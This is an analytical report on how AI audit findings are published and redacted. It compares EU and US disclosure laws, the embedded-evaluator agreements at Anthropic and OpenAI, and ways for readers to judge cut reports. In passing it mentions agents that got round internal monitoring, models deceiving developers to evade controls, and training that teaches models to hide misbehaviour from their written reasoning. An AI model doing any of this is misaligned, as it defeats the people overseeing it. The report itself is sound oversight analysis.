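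Readers may also mistake a bare statement that a review took place for a clean result. "An independent auditor examined our safety filter in May" would be true whether the filter missed 12% of harmful requests or 90%. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this distinction in its title. Charnock and colleagues defend such statements on the grounds that they at least stop reviews from taking place entirely out of public view, and that some developers might agree to nothing more. A journalist or legislator who knows that a review exists can ask for the results. The statement should make clear that the findings are unpublished and that the review does not amount to approval. Readers should be especially wary if the contract has an exit clause that lets the company block publication, because a company has more reason to use it when the findings are bad.

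## What do current laws require to be reported, and to whom?

An exit clause does not exempt a company from a legal duty to publish, but few laws impose that duty on AI audits. The main ones are the EU's Digital Services Act, a New York City law on hiring tools, and an Illinois law that will apply to the largest AI developers from 2028. Other laws require developers to report on themselves, or regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. METR's reviews at Anthropic and OpenAI were voluntary, so the companies' agreements with METR determined what the public could read.

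### Laws that make companies publish an audit

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to pay for their own yearly audits. The auditor must declare any interests, describe the audit's scope and methods, and give the main findings and an opinion. Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must also recommend changes and a timetable for them. The platform then has one month to adopt an implementation report setting out what it will do about each recommendation. If it rejects one, it must explain why and describe any alternative measures.

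Article 42 requires the platform to send both reports without undue delay to the European Commission and to the national regulator in the country where it is established, and to publish them within three months of receiving the audit report. The platform may cut information from the public versions if it considers that publication might reveal confidential information about itself or its users, create significant security weaknesses, undermine public security or harm users. The authorities still get the complete reports and the platform's reasons for the cuts, so a regulator can compare the two versions if it suspects that the platform has cut too much. Article 42 does not require the platform to give its reasons to the public.

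New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to make or substantially assist hiring and promotion decisions. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website before using the tool. The city's rules require the summary to include the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the number whose group is unknown, the selection or scoring rates, and the impact ratios. The summary must stay up for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool. The full report can remain private, and the employer does not have to file it with the city.

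The summary includes counts as well as ratios, so a reader can check the arithmetic. But the rules let several employers rely on one audit with pooled data, and a pooled ratio can be very different from the ratio at any one employer, as the example of employers A and B showed.

Illinois will be the first US state to require independent audits of the developers of the most advanced models, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires them of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

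Each such company must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first meets this definition, whichever is later. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied with the act's main section, explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. It must also cover the auditor's methods, the kinds of information reviewed, and any conflicts of interest. The report does not have to list requests for information that the company refused, although Kalkar and colleagues would want these on record.

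The Illinois audit tests compliance, not how dangerous a model is. The act's main section requires each large developer to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Because the company writes the framework itself, an auditor could find that it had complied fully with a weak framework, and that result would not be evidence of safety.

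The auditor delivers the report to the company. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must post a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports could appear well after January 2028.

The two state offices can also ask for access to the report, but the company may make the same redactions first, so the act gives them no right to read more of the audit than the public can. The attorney general might still obtain the full text in a lawsuit, and the company must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

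Illinois allows companies to make redactions necessary to protect their trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The published version must describe each redaction and give the reason for it, as far as the need for secrecy allows. The Digital Services Act does not require this public explanation, but the explanation is hard to test when nobody in government has seen the redacted text. On balance, the European arrangement seems safer.

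The European penalties are also much larger. Fines under the Digital Services Act can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. In Illinois, a company that fails to publish a proper report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Even for the smallest company the Illinois act covers, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

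### Laws that make developers report on themselves

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them, and its chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models. By the time a signatory releases such a model, it must give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies. The report describes the model, the company's risk assessment and safeguards, and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company may redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it.

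As Charnock and colleagues point out, the Code also requires companies to have qualified outside evaluators test these models, except in some cases, such as when a company cannot find a suitable evaluator. The company must include any available reports by these evaluators in its Model Report, but only as far as existing confidentiality duties permit, so a confidentiality agreement can keep an evaluator's findings out. The AI Office could still use its powers under the AI Act to demand the documents, but it would need to know which ones to request.

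The public is entitled only to a summary of the Model Report, and only if, and as far as, publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. Signatories may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would make their safeguards less effective.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, though providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The act let the Commission fine providers only from August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, must show that they comply with the act in some other way.

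In the United States, California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Illinois later copied much of it almost word for word. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a transparency report whenever a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model. Developers below the $500 million threshold need only give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

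A company could probably meet this last requirement by naming the evaluator and describing the work in a sentence or two, without reporting the evaluator's conclusions. An analysis for a California Assembly committee notes that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. The bill does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. That prohibition might apply to a summary that reported only an evaluator's favourable results.

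California allows redactions on the same grounds that Illinois later adopted, and requires companies to explain them. Companies must keep the unredacted text of their transparency reports for five years but do not have to send it to any authority.

Large developers in California must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois has the same 24-hour rule but allows only 72 hours for other critical incidents.

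The governor signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it will take effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers replaced much of the original text with language from California's law and dropped a requirement to hire outside auditors (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). According to the law firm Davis Polk, frontier developers will have to publish a transparency report when they release a model and report critical incidents to the state's Department of Financial Services. A new office in that department can make further rules, so reporting duties may grow without new legislation.

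### Laws that regulate auditors

In September 2026 California enacted two laws about auditors that add little to what the public can read about any particular company. The final text of the first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets up a system for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Companies do not have to hire one. The state's Government Operations Agency must publish its criteria by January 1, 2028. Each IVO will report every year to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than a year after its designation. The report covers the IVO's standards and methods, changes in its governance or funding that bear on its independence, and any changes to the information in its application. The report does not have to include any findings, and the IVO may redact it on much the same grounds as a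 developer may under SB 53.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes the second law, which sets fuller requirements for audit reports. The law covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may offer or carry out these audits. The auditor must give the company a report with the scope, the results and their supporting documents, and, where appropriate, a way to address each deficiency. The report must also list anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in evidence or access. This is close to what Kalkar and colleagues propose.

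AB 1405 entitles only the audited company to receive the audit report. Neither the company nor the auditor has to publish it or file it with the state, although the auditor must keep it for at least ten years. The public registry will describe the auditors and their procedures, not their findings. Earlier versions of the bill would have banned auditors from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances. The final text dropped this ban, so an auditor could in principle publish, but companies can put the same ban in their contracts.

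Kalkar and colleagues describe a smaller pilot, enacted by Connecticut in May 2026, that lets the state approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state. Participation is voluntary, so a company that expects a poor result can stay out.

Congress is considering wider requirements. Kalkar and colleagues list two proposals under which licensed IVOs would assess frontier developers or their models twice a year: the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, and the FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July. Neither had become law by early December 2026. That month, the AI policy publication Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a revised FRONTIER AI Act would leave stronger state laws in place. The Great American draft would override some state laws on AI governance.

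A federal law could also replace the Illinois audits without overriding state law, because Illinois lets a developer comply instead with a designated federal law that requires substantially equivalent independent audits. The act does not specify whether an audit would count as equivalent if its report stayed confidential.

### The rules compared

| Law | Who must report | What authorities receive | What the public receives | When | What may be removed from the public version |
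|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines | Complete audit and implementation reports | Both reports, with cuts | Within three months of receiving the audit report | Confidential information, security weaknesses, anything that might undermine public security or harm users |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most capable models | Model Report, with almost no redactions | A summary, where needed to deal with systemic risk | To the AI Office by release | Commercial secrets, details that would weaken safeguards |
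| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | No routine filing | Summary of the bias audit | Before using the tool | No redaction rule, but only the summary is due |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Incident reports, and large developers' summaries of internal-use risks | Transparency report | By release | Trade secrets, material affecting cybersecurity, public safety or national security, anything another law protects |
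| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Incident reports | Transparency report | By release, from 2027 | Probably the same as California, whose text it largely follows |
| Illinois SB 315 (audit) | Large frontier developers | Redacted audit report | The same redacted report and a summary | Within 30 days of receiving the report, from 2028 | Same grounds as California |
| California SB 813 | IVOs | Yearly report on methods and independence | No publication duty for the report | First report at least a year after designation | Same grounds as California |
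| California AB 1405 | Registered auditors | Registration details | Registry entry without findings | From 2029 | Trade secrets in the auditor's procedures |

### Can people request a report from an agency?

Freedom of information laws let people request records that public bodies hold. If an agency had the full, unredacted audit report, a journalist could request it, and the agency would have to justify a refusal. Legislators can prevent this by exempting the report from these laws or by ensuring that the agency never receives a copy.

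The Illinois General Assembly exempted incident reports, assessments of risks from internal use, unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from the state's Freedom of Information Act. The state's AI act never requires a company to hand over an unredacted audit report, so the exemption for those reports presumably covers copies the state gets in some other way, such as through an investigation. Another exemption is meant for reports by employees, but it refers to Section 30 of the AI act, while the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. This looks like a drafting error, and a court may have to decide whether those reports are exempt.

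California's SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use risk assessments and employees' reports from the state's Public Records Act. SB 813 and AB 1405 contain no exemptions of their own. If the state obtained an audit report while investigating an auditor under AB 1405, public access to it would depend on the general rules on public records. In New York City, a public records request for a full bias audit would usually fail because the city does not routinely receive these audits.

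EU law gives requesters more scope to argue for disclosure. Regulation 1049/2001, a general regulation on access to documents, covers documents held by the Commission, including the complete audit reports under the Digital Services Act. The Commission can refuse a request if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or the purpose of inspections, investigations and audits, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A requester can argue that such an interest exists and can challenge a refusal in court.

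The exemptions have a reasonable purpose. Companies may write more candid incident reports and risk assessments if competitors cannot request them, and some of this material could help an attacker. But agencies can already withhold trade secrets and security details from a record while releasing the rest. A blanket exemption also covers information that would be harmless to release, and makes it harder to discover that an agency received a serious warning and did nothing.

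### What stays unpublished

METR's evaluator found a flaw in Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. If a company in California found such a flaw during its own risk assessment, it might mention the flaw in its confidential summary to the Office of Emergency Services, but SB 53 would not require it to publish the details. In Illinois, an auditor from 2028 would have to report the flaw only if it amounted to a material deviation from the act's requirements or belonged in the assessment of internal controls. The company could then redact it on cybersecurity grounds, which would be sensible until the flaw was fixed, but the act does not require the company to restore the text afterward.

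Serious incidents can also fall outside the reporting duties. Most of the definition of a critical safety incident in California and Illinois requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and as far as is known, the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the developer is running a test designed to provoke that behaviour. It is arguable whether the agents' conduct met this part of the definition. Even if it did, the state would receive only a short statement about the incident, and the public would have to wait for an annual report that anonymises and combines the information. California's first report is due from January 2027 and Illinois's by January 2029.

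The frontier laws also do not cover most organisations that use AI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that the RAISE Act does not treat companies as frontier developers if they only use, host or build on other companies' models. A bank that bought a model to help judge loan applications would have no duty under the act to publish an audit of the model's performance. New York City's Local Law 144 does let job applicants look up how often a hiring tool selected people in each group. But it gives them no right to the full audit, and the published figures cannot show whether the tool assessed any one applicant correctly.

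## Who decides what is cut, and how can readers trust a redacted report?

Where no law requires an audit, the contract between the company and the auditor determines who may cut what from the report. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced new contracts for embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. An embedded assessor sees far more than someone who tests a model from outside, so the company is likely to want far more removed from the report.

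### The agreements of autumn 2026

Anthropic announced its terms first, on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff members get employee-like access. METR publishes its own results, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stressed that Anthropic has no veto, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) stressed that Anthropic could still remove some sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

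OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four assessors. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, will examine training, testing and internal use. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that existing tests may have missed. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

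| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the work | Six people with employee-like access | Six people for four months | Six weeks, with access to a handful of models |
| Who writes the report | METR | Apollo Research | Transluce |
| What the company may keep out | Non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but no finding simply because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
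| What the assessor may say about the cuts | Whether there were any, and whether findings depended on them | How they affect the conclusions and readers' ability to judge them | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

Each of these assessors has editorial control, so the company cannot rewrite a conclusion, but that control is worth less if the company can remove the evidence. An auditor could be free to call a safeguard weak but have to omit every test result that would persuade a sceptical reader. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, argues that repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Outsiders cannot repeat a test if the company has removed its description.

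Anthropic had described its right to redact as narrow, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after the announcement, describes a right to redact any non-public information. That covers nearly everything an embedded assessor learns, since assessors work inside the company to see what the public cannot. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The state laws in California and Illinois, by contrast, list the acceptable grounds for redaction.

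Anthropic's general reason for withholding information is that some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. It gave a more specific reason for the cuts to the October assessment, which were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, because the assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and a rival could learn from the answer. The motive is also not purely selfish if one thinks that a faster race is more dangerous. But legislators will have to debate regulation without most of the best evidence. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessment has already prompted calls for regulation.

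Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that a company should not be able to cut a finding merely because it is unfavourable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement from Apollo Research that describes the same limit in its agreement with OpenAI. The limit rules out the most obvious abuse, but it will be hard to enforce because unfavourable findings from inside a company are almost always confidential as well, so the company can cite confidentiality instead.

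A better test is whether the company would have cut the same kind of information if it had been favourable. Suppose an auditor tests two monitoring systems equally often and finds that one catches 95% of misbehaving agents and the other 40%. The company publishes the 95% and removes the 40% as a security detail. The security concern may be genuine, since an attacker would like to know which system is weaker, but readers are left with far too good an impression of the monitoring. Publishing only the average, 67.5%, would hide which system is weaker without overstating how well the two perform overall.

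Delaying a report does less damage than redacting it because readers eventually get the text. Companies have a good reason to ask for a delay when they need time to fix a fault. But a delayed report doesn't help customers who choose a model before it comes out, and a delay with no end date can block publication entirely.

### What employees tell the auditor

Apollo Research may publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo would need a formal statement from OpenAI or other proof, such as server logs, before publishing that. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

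One argument for this rule is that employees can be wrong, and a casual remark is poor evidence for a public accusation. But the rule also gives the company a say over evidence that contradicts it, and a formal company statement can be wrong too. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions. One concerned training pressure on a model's written reasoning, which can teach the model to leave signs of misbehaviour out of that reasoning. Anthropic first answered that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that it might not have been negligible.

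METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, so that it could compare the checklist with what they believed. It had done one interview by publication and found no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak evidence, but the design is good because an employee who doesn't know the official answer can contradict it unintentionally, which is much easier than doing so deliberately.

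### What the critics object to

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Many safety researchers told NPR that the November agreements fell far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

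OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to talk to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Anthropic also notes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The lack of standards explains why the agreements differ, but not why OpenAI's are narrower than what Altman promised.

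The assessors are open about the limits on their access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more during the pilot, and will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such conditions "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo may soon need to use that right, since Nightingale's researchers think the access limits could prevent it from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (December 4, 2026).

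Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, which OpenAI undertook voluntarily, but does not think it meets Altman's commitment. That assessment seems fair. Narrow access can make a report look more open, because an auditor who has seen few secrets has few to remove. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a company's candour. Transluce's staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its report will contain nothing about such models, and readers may not notice the omission unless Transluce points it out.

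### When the company can block the whole report

As recently as May 2026, Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review of part of its February risk report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* discloses this veto power, which Anthropic held while the two organizations were still piloting the review process. Anthropic did not use the veto, even though METR judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and it made no redactions.

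Anthropic also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so readers could have noticed if no review had appeared. This protection matters because exit clauses distort the whole body of published audits. Suppose companies commission ten audits and four have unfavorable findings. If the companies block three of those four, readers see seven reports, one of them unfavorable. The unfavorable share appears to be 14% when it is 40%, even if every published report is honest. If auditors announce each audit at the start, readers at least know that three reports are missing.

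A broad enough right to redact lets a company come close to opting out of disclosure. In METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could have removed nearly all the non-public information. Readers still got a useful report because OpenAI used this right sparingly, though the contract did not require it to.

Anthropic's restraint in May is also mildly reassuring, but it was not a severe test because METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk was very low. A company would be under much more pressure if an auditor found a serious danger, and that is when written limits matter most. For its 2025 review, METR had relied on an informal understanding that Anthropic would check the text for leaks of confidential information but would not approve METR's conclusions. Anthropic kept to this, but an informal understanding gives an auditor little to point to in a dispute.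 In May METR wanted future publication reviews to cover only redactions, and Anthropic gave up its veto in the October agreement.

### Marking each cut

A reader of a redacted report first needs to know where the gaps are. In its 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic marked each cut in place and gave two general reasons for the cuts, preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information. The cuts were fairly small and covered technical matters such as how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ across generations. METR, which had read both the redacted and unredacted versions, confirmed that the marks were accurate. Without that confirmation, readers could not have known whether Anthropic had also made unmarked cuts.

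A stated reason for a redaction proves little by itself, because readers cannot see whether it fits the missing text. METR checked Anthropic's reasons in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026). Anthropic had made five cuts to its report on Claude Opus 4.6, each with a footnote. It attributed four to "intellectual property protection" and one to "public safety reasons". METR found that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It would also have added "operational security" to the public safety label. These corrections are small, but readers could not have made them. METR also thought that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside.

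Redaction marks also cannot show what evidence the company left out of the report from the start, so a report with no redactions can tell readers less than one with many. The part of the February risk report that METR reviewed in May had no redactions, but it relied heavily on unpublished material, including internal tests and a survey of 16 employees that Anthropic only summarised. METR did not examine whether leaving this material out was appropriate.

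### Does the missing text matter?

Auditors can help by stating whether any cut could change a reader's view of the conclusions. METR asked this and three other questions about Anthropic's redactions in October 2025 and March 2026: what the cuts covered, whether the stated reasons were sound, and whether the cuts reasonably balanced the company's interests against the public's.

In the 2025 report, METR found that only two sets of cuts were material. One removed estimates of how much more "effective compute" Anthropic had used to train Claude Opus 4. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as more computing power. The other removed details of how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. METR agreed that the numbers should stay secret but recommended a summary. The published report then disclosed that Anthropic had shared an effective compute estimate with METR, and gave some details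 of how the two models differed. Readers could therefore tell which missing facts mattered and what they were about. In March 2026, by contrast, METR reported that the redacted information had not greatly influenced its conclusions.

The Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 covered four companies, which had to approve what METR could disclose from its private reports to them. METR stated once, near the top, that no company had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions except where noted. This is brief, but readers still have to find the exceptions in the text.

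The statement in METR's October assessment is much less reassuring, because it discloses that most of the best evidence was missing. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some of the cuts were hard to describe clearly without revealing confidential information. Much of the missing evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to weigh it, so the full text might not settle the question.

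Whether a cut is material also depends on whose question the auditor is answering. METR's statements concern its own conclusions, which are mostly about catastrophic risk. A cut passage about how a company handles customer data could be irrelevant to those conclusions but very important to a customer.

### Someone who has read the full text

Some distortions show up only when an outsider compares the public and private versions. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested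 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its central estimate, but it did not show how close the figure was to 2 or how uncertain the company was. METR published its comparison in November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reader with only the public version would have struggled to reach that second conclusion.

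A reviewer's assurance has limits too, because the company usually chooses the reviewer, and the reviewer may depend on the company for data. In 2025, for example, METR could not directly verify the estimates of effective compute. In the employee survey behind the February 2026 risk report, Anthropic followed up with five people whose first answers implied a higher risk. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard to change their answers, but it had received only summaries of the exchanges.

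A company's private answers can also change a reviewer's conclusions in ways readers cannot check. In its March 2026 review, METR dropped some criticisms and softened others after Anthropic sent it more information. It labelled the dropped ones "issue resolved by private correspondence". It also published an inconvenient detail from that correspondence, that an automated scan of Anthropic's training tasks had failed for 4% of them. The labels show readers which criticisms METR dropped because of private information, but not whether that information justified dropping them.

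Cotra's deeper objection is that companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute, so the reviewer has to exercise judgement and the public has to trust it. This objection is strong when the reviewer is assessing whether the risk is low. It is weaker when the reviewer is assessing whether the public version fairly represents the private one, because a careful reader with both texts can usually tell. Outside reviewers are probably most reliable on this narrower question.

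### Who settles a disagreement?

Transluce must first take a dispute over redactions to its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly if the earlier steps are not enough. The committee will receive the unredacted findings, so at least one body other than OpenAI's management can compare them with the redacted version. But the committee is part of OpenAI's organisation, and the terms Transluce has published do not provide for an outside arbitrator.

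Brundage and colleagues proposed such an arbitrator for disputes over redactions. The arbitrator would read the disputed passage, the company's reason for cutting it and perhaps a milder wording from the auditor. If the arbitrator ruled for the company, readers would know that someone without a stake in the outcome had found the cut justified, but not that the finding was correct. The arbitrator would also need enough technical knowledge to tell a real trade secret from an embarrassing number, and would have to rule before the report was out of date. Arbitration also helps only if the auditor objects, and an auditor who hopes for more work from the company may accept an unjustified cut.

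### A fingerprint of the full text

A cryptographic commitment lets anyone who later obtains the full report check whether the company or the auditor has changed it since the redacted version was published. The auditor runs the full text through a hash function, a standard procedure that turns any text into a short string of characters, and publishes the string with the redacted report. Changing even a comma produces a completely different string, and with a good hash function such as SHA-256, there is no known practical way to find another text that gives the same string. A court that obtains the full report three years later can hash its copy and compare the result with the published string.

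The auditor has to add a long random number to the text before hashing it. Otherwise an outsider could use the hash to work out what was cut. If the only missing item were a whole-number percentage, they could insert each value from 0 to 100, hash all 101 versions and see which one matched. A 256-bit random number has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, which is too many to try. The auditor keeps the number with the full report and hands both over when someone needs to check the text.

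If the whole report has one fingerprint, nobody can check it without seeing the whole report. The auditor can instead hash each passage separately, with its own random number, and combine the results in pairs until a single string remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. A regulator could then check one disputed passage without reading the others. In a report of 1,000 passages, the check needs only about ten extra strings, because ten rounds of pairing can combine up to 1,024 passages.

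This version also lets ordinary readers check the report immediately. They can hash the visible passages, use the published strings in place of the hidden ones, and see whether the result matches the auditor's original fingerprint. In practice, someone would write a small program for this. If it matches, nobody has altered the visible passages or silently dropped others since the auditor made the fingerprint. The check can expose changes made during the company's review only if the auditor made the fingerprint before sending the report for redaction.

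A fingerprint can be made from any text, so it doesn't show whether the report is true, whether the auditor saw enough, or whether a cut was justified. It is also useless if every copy of the full report disappears, so it works best alongside a duty to keep the report. For most readers today, a frank statement about material redactions would be more useful. But fingerprints cost little to make, and they would make it much riskier to tamper with a report that a court or regulator might later read.

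### Checks for a reader

A reader with only the public version can still learn a good deal by checking these points in order:

1. Find out who wrote the document and who could change it. A company's summary of an audit deserves less trust than an auditor's own report with some passages removed.
2. Check whether the company could have blocked publication. If it could, look for other audits that the company or the auditor announced and never published.
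3. Compare the auditor's question with the access the auditor had, including any refused requests. If the access was too narrow to answer the question, the redactions hardly matter.
4. See whether each cut has a mark and a reason. If there are no marks, look for a statement that nothing is missing, and don't assume it.
5. Read the redaction statement literally. "No important redactions" may mean only that nothing important to the auditor's own conclusions is missing.
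6. Take each main conclusion and ask whether the remaining evidence supports it. In METR's October assessment of Anthropic, most of the best evidence is missing, so a reader should treat the conclusions as the opinion of experts who have seen it.
7. Look for cuts that favour the company, such as a published success rate beside a missing failure rate for a similar system.
8. Find out who else has read the full text, such as a regulator, a board committee or a second reviewer, and whether any of them has publicly disagreed with the auditor.

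## When does publishing a finding create danger?

Companies often cite security when they cut something from a report, and sometimes they are right. Publishing four kinds of detail can do damage: an unfixed security weakness, a working way to bypass a model's safeguards, knowledge useful for biological or chemical harm, and test questions, which lose their value once developers or models have seen them. These need different treatment, mainly because a repair ends the danger from only some of them.

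### When secrecy helps the defender

Peter Swire's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) explains how the computer security maxim "there is no security through obscurity" and the military proverb "loose lips sink ships" can both be right. Swire compares how much disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Supporters of open-source software, whose code anyone can read, assume that attackers could find most flaws anyway and that outside readers will help to fix them. Military planners assume that the enemy would learn a lot from disclosure and that outsiders could contribute little.

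Which assumption holds depends largely on how long the secret would last without disclosure. Swire's factors include how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt, whether they share what they learn, and how far the defender can change the defence between attempts. A hidden trench may stop the only assault it ever faces, but someone attacking software can often try thousands of times with little effort and post the results online, so defenders shouldn't count on a flaw staying hidden. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) notes that the model ranks these factors as high or low without putting numbers on them. The model helps to organise an argument but can't settle a close case.

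The same post mentions surveillance as a case where secrecy helps the defender a great deal. When a chatbot refuses a request, the user knows immediately that the attempt has failed and can reword it. A monitor that silently flags conversations for later review reveals much less. An auditor therefore has a stronger reason to withhold details of the monitor than details of a filter that anyone can probe.

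Applied to the four kinds of detail, the model gives roughly these answers:

| Detail | Who may know already | How fast a repair can be | Can anyone repair it? | What to publish, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfixed security weakness | Perhaps nobody, but others may be looking | Days to months | Usually | Details after the repair or at a deadline |
| Way past a safeguard | Often other users, who can experiment freely | Hours to block one wording, months to retrain a model | Often only in part | Failure rates early, the method after a repair, exact wording last if at all |
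| Biological or chemical knowledge | Specialists, most of whom would never misuse it | No repair | No | Conclusions only |
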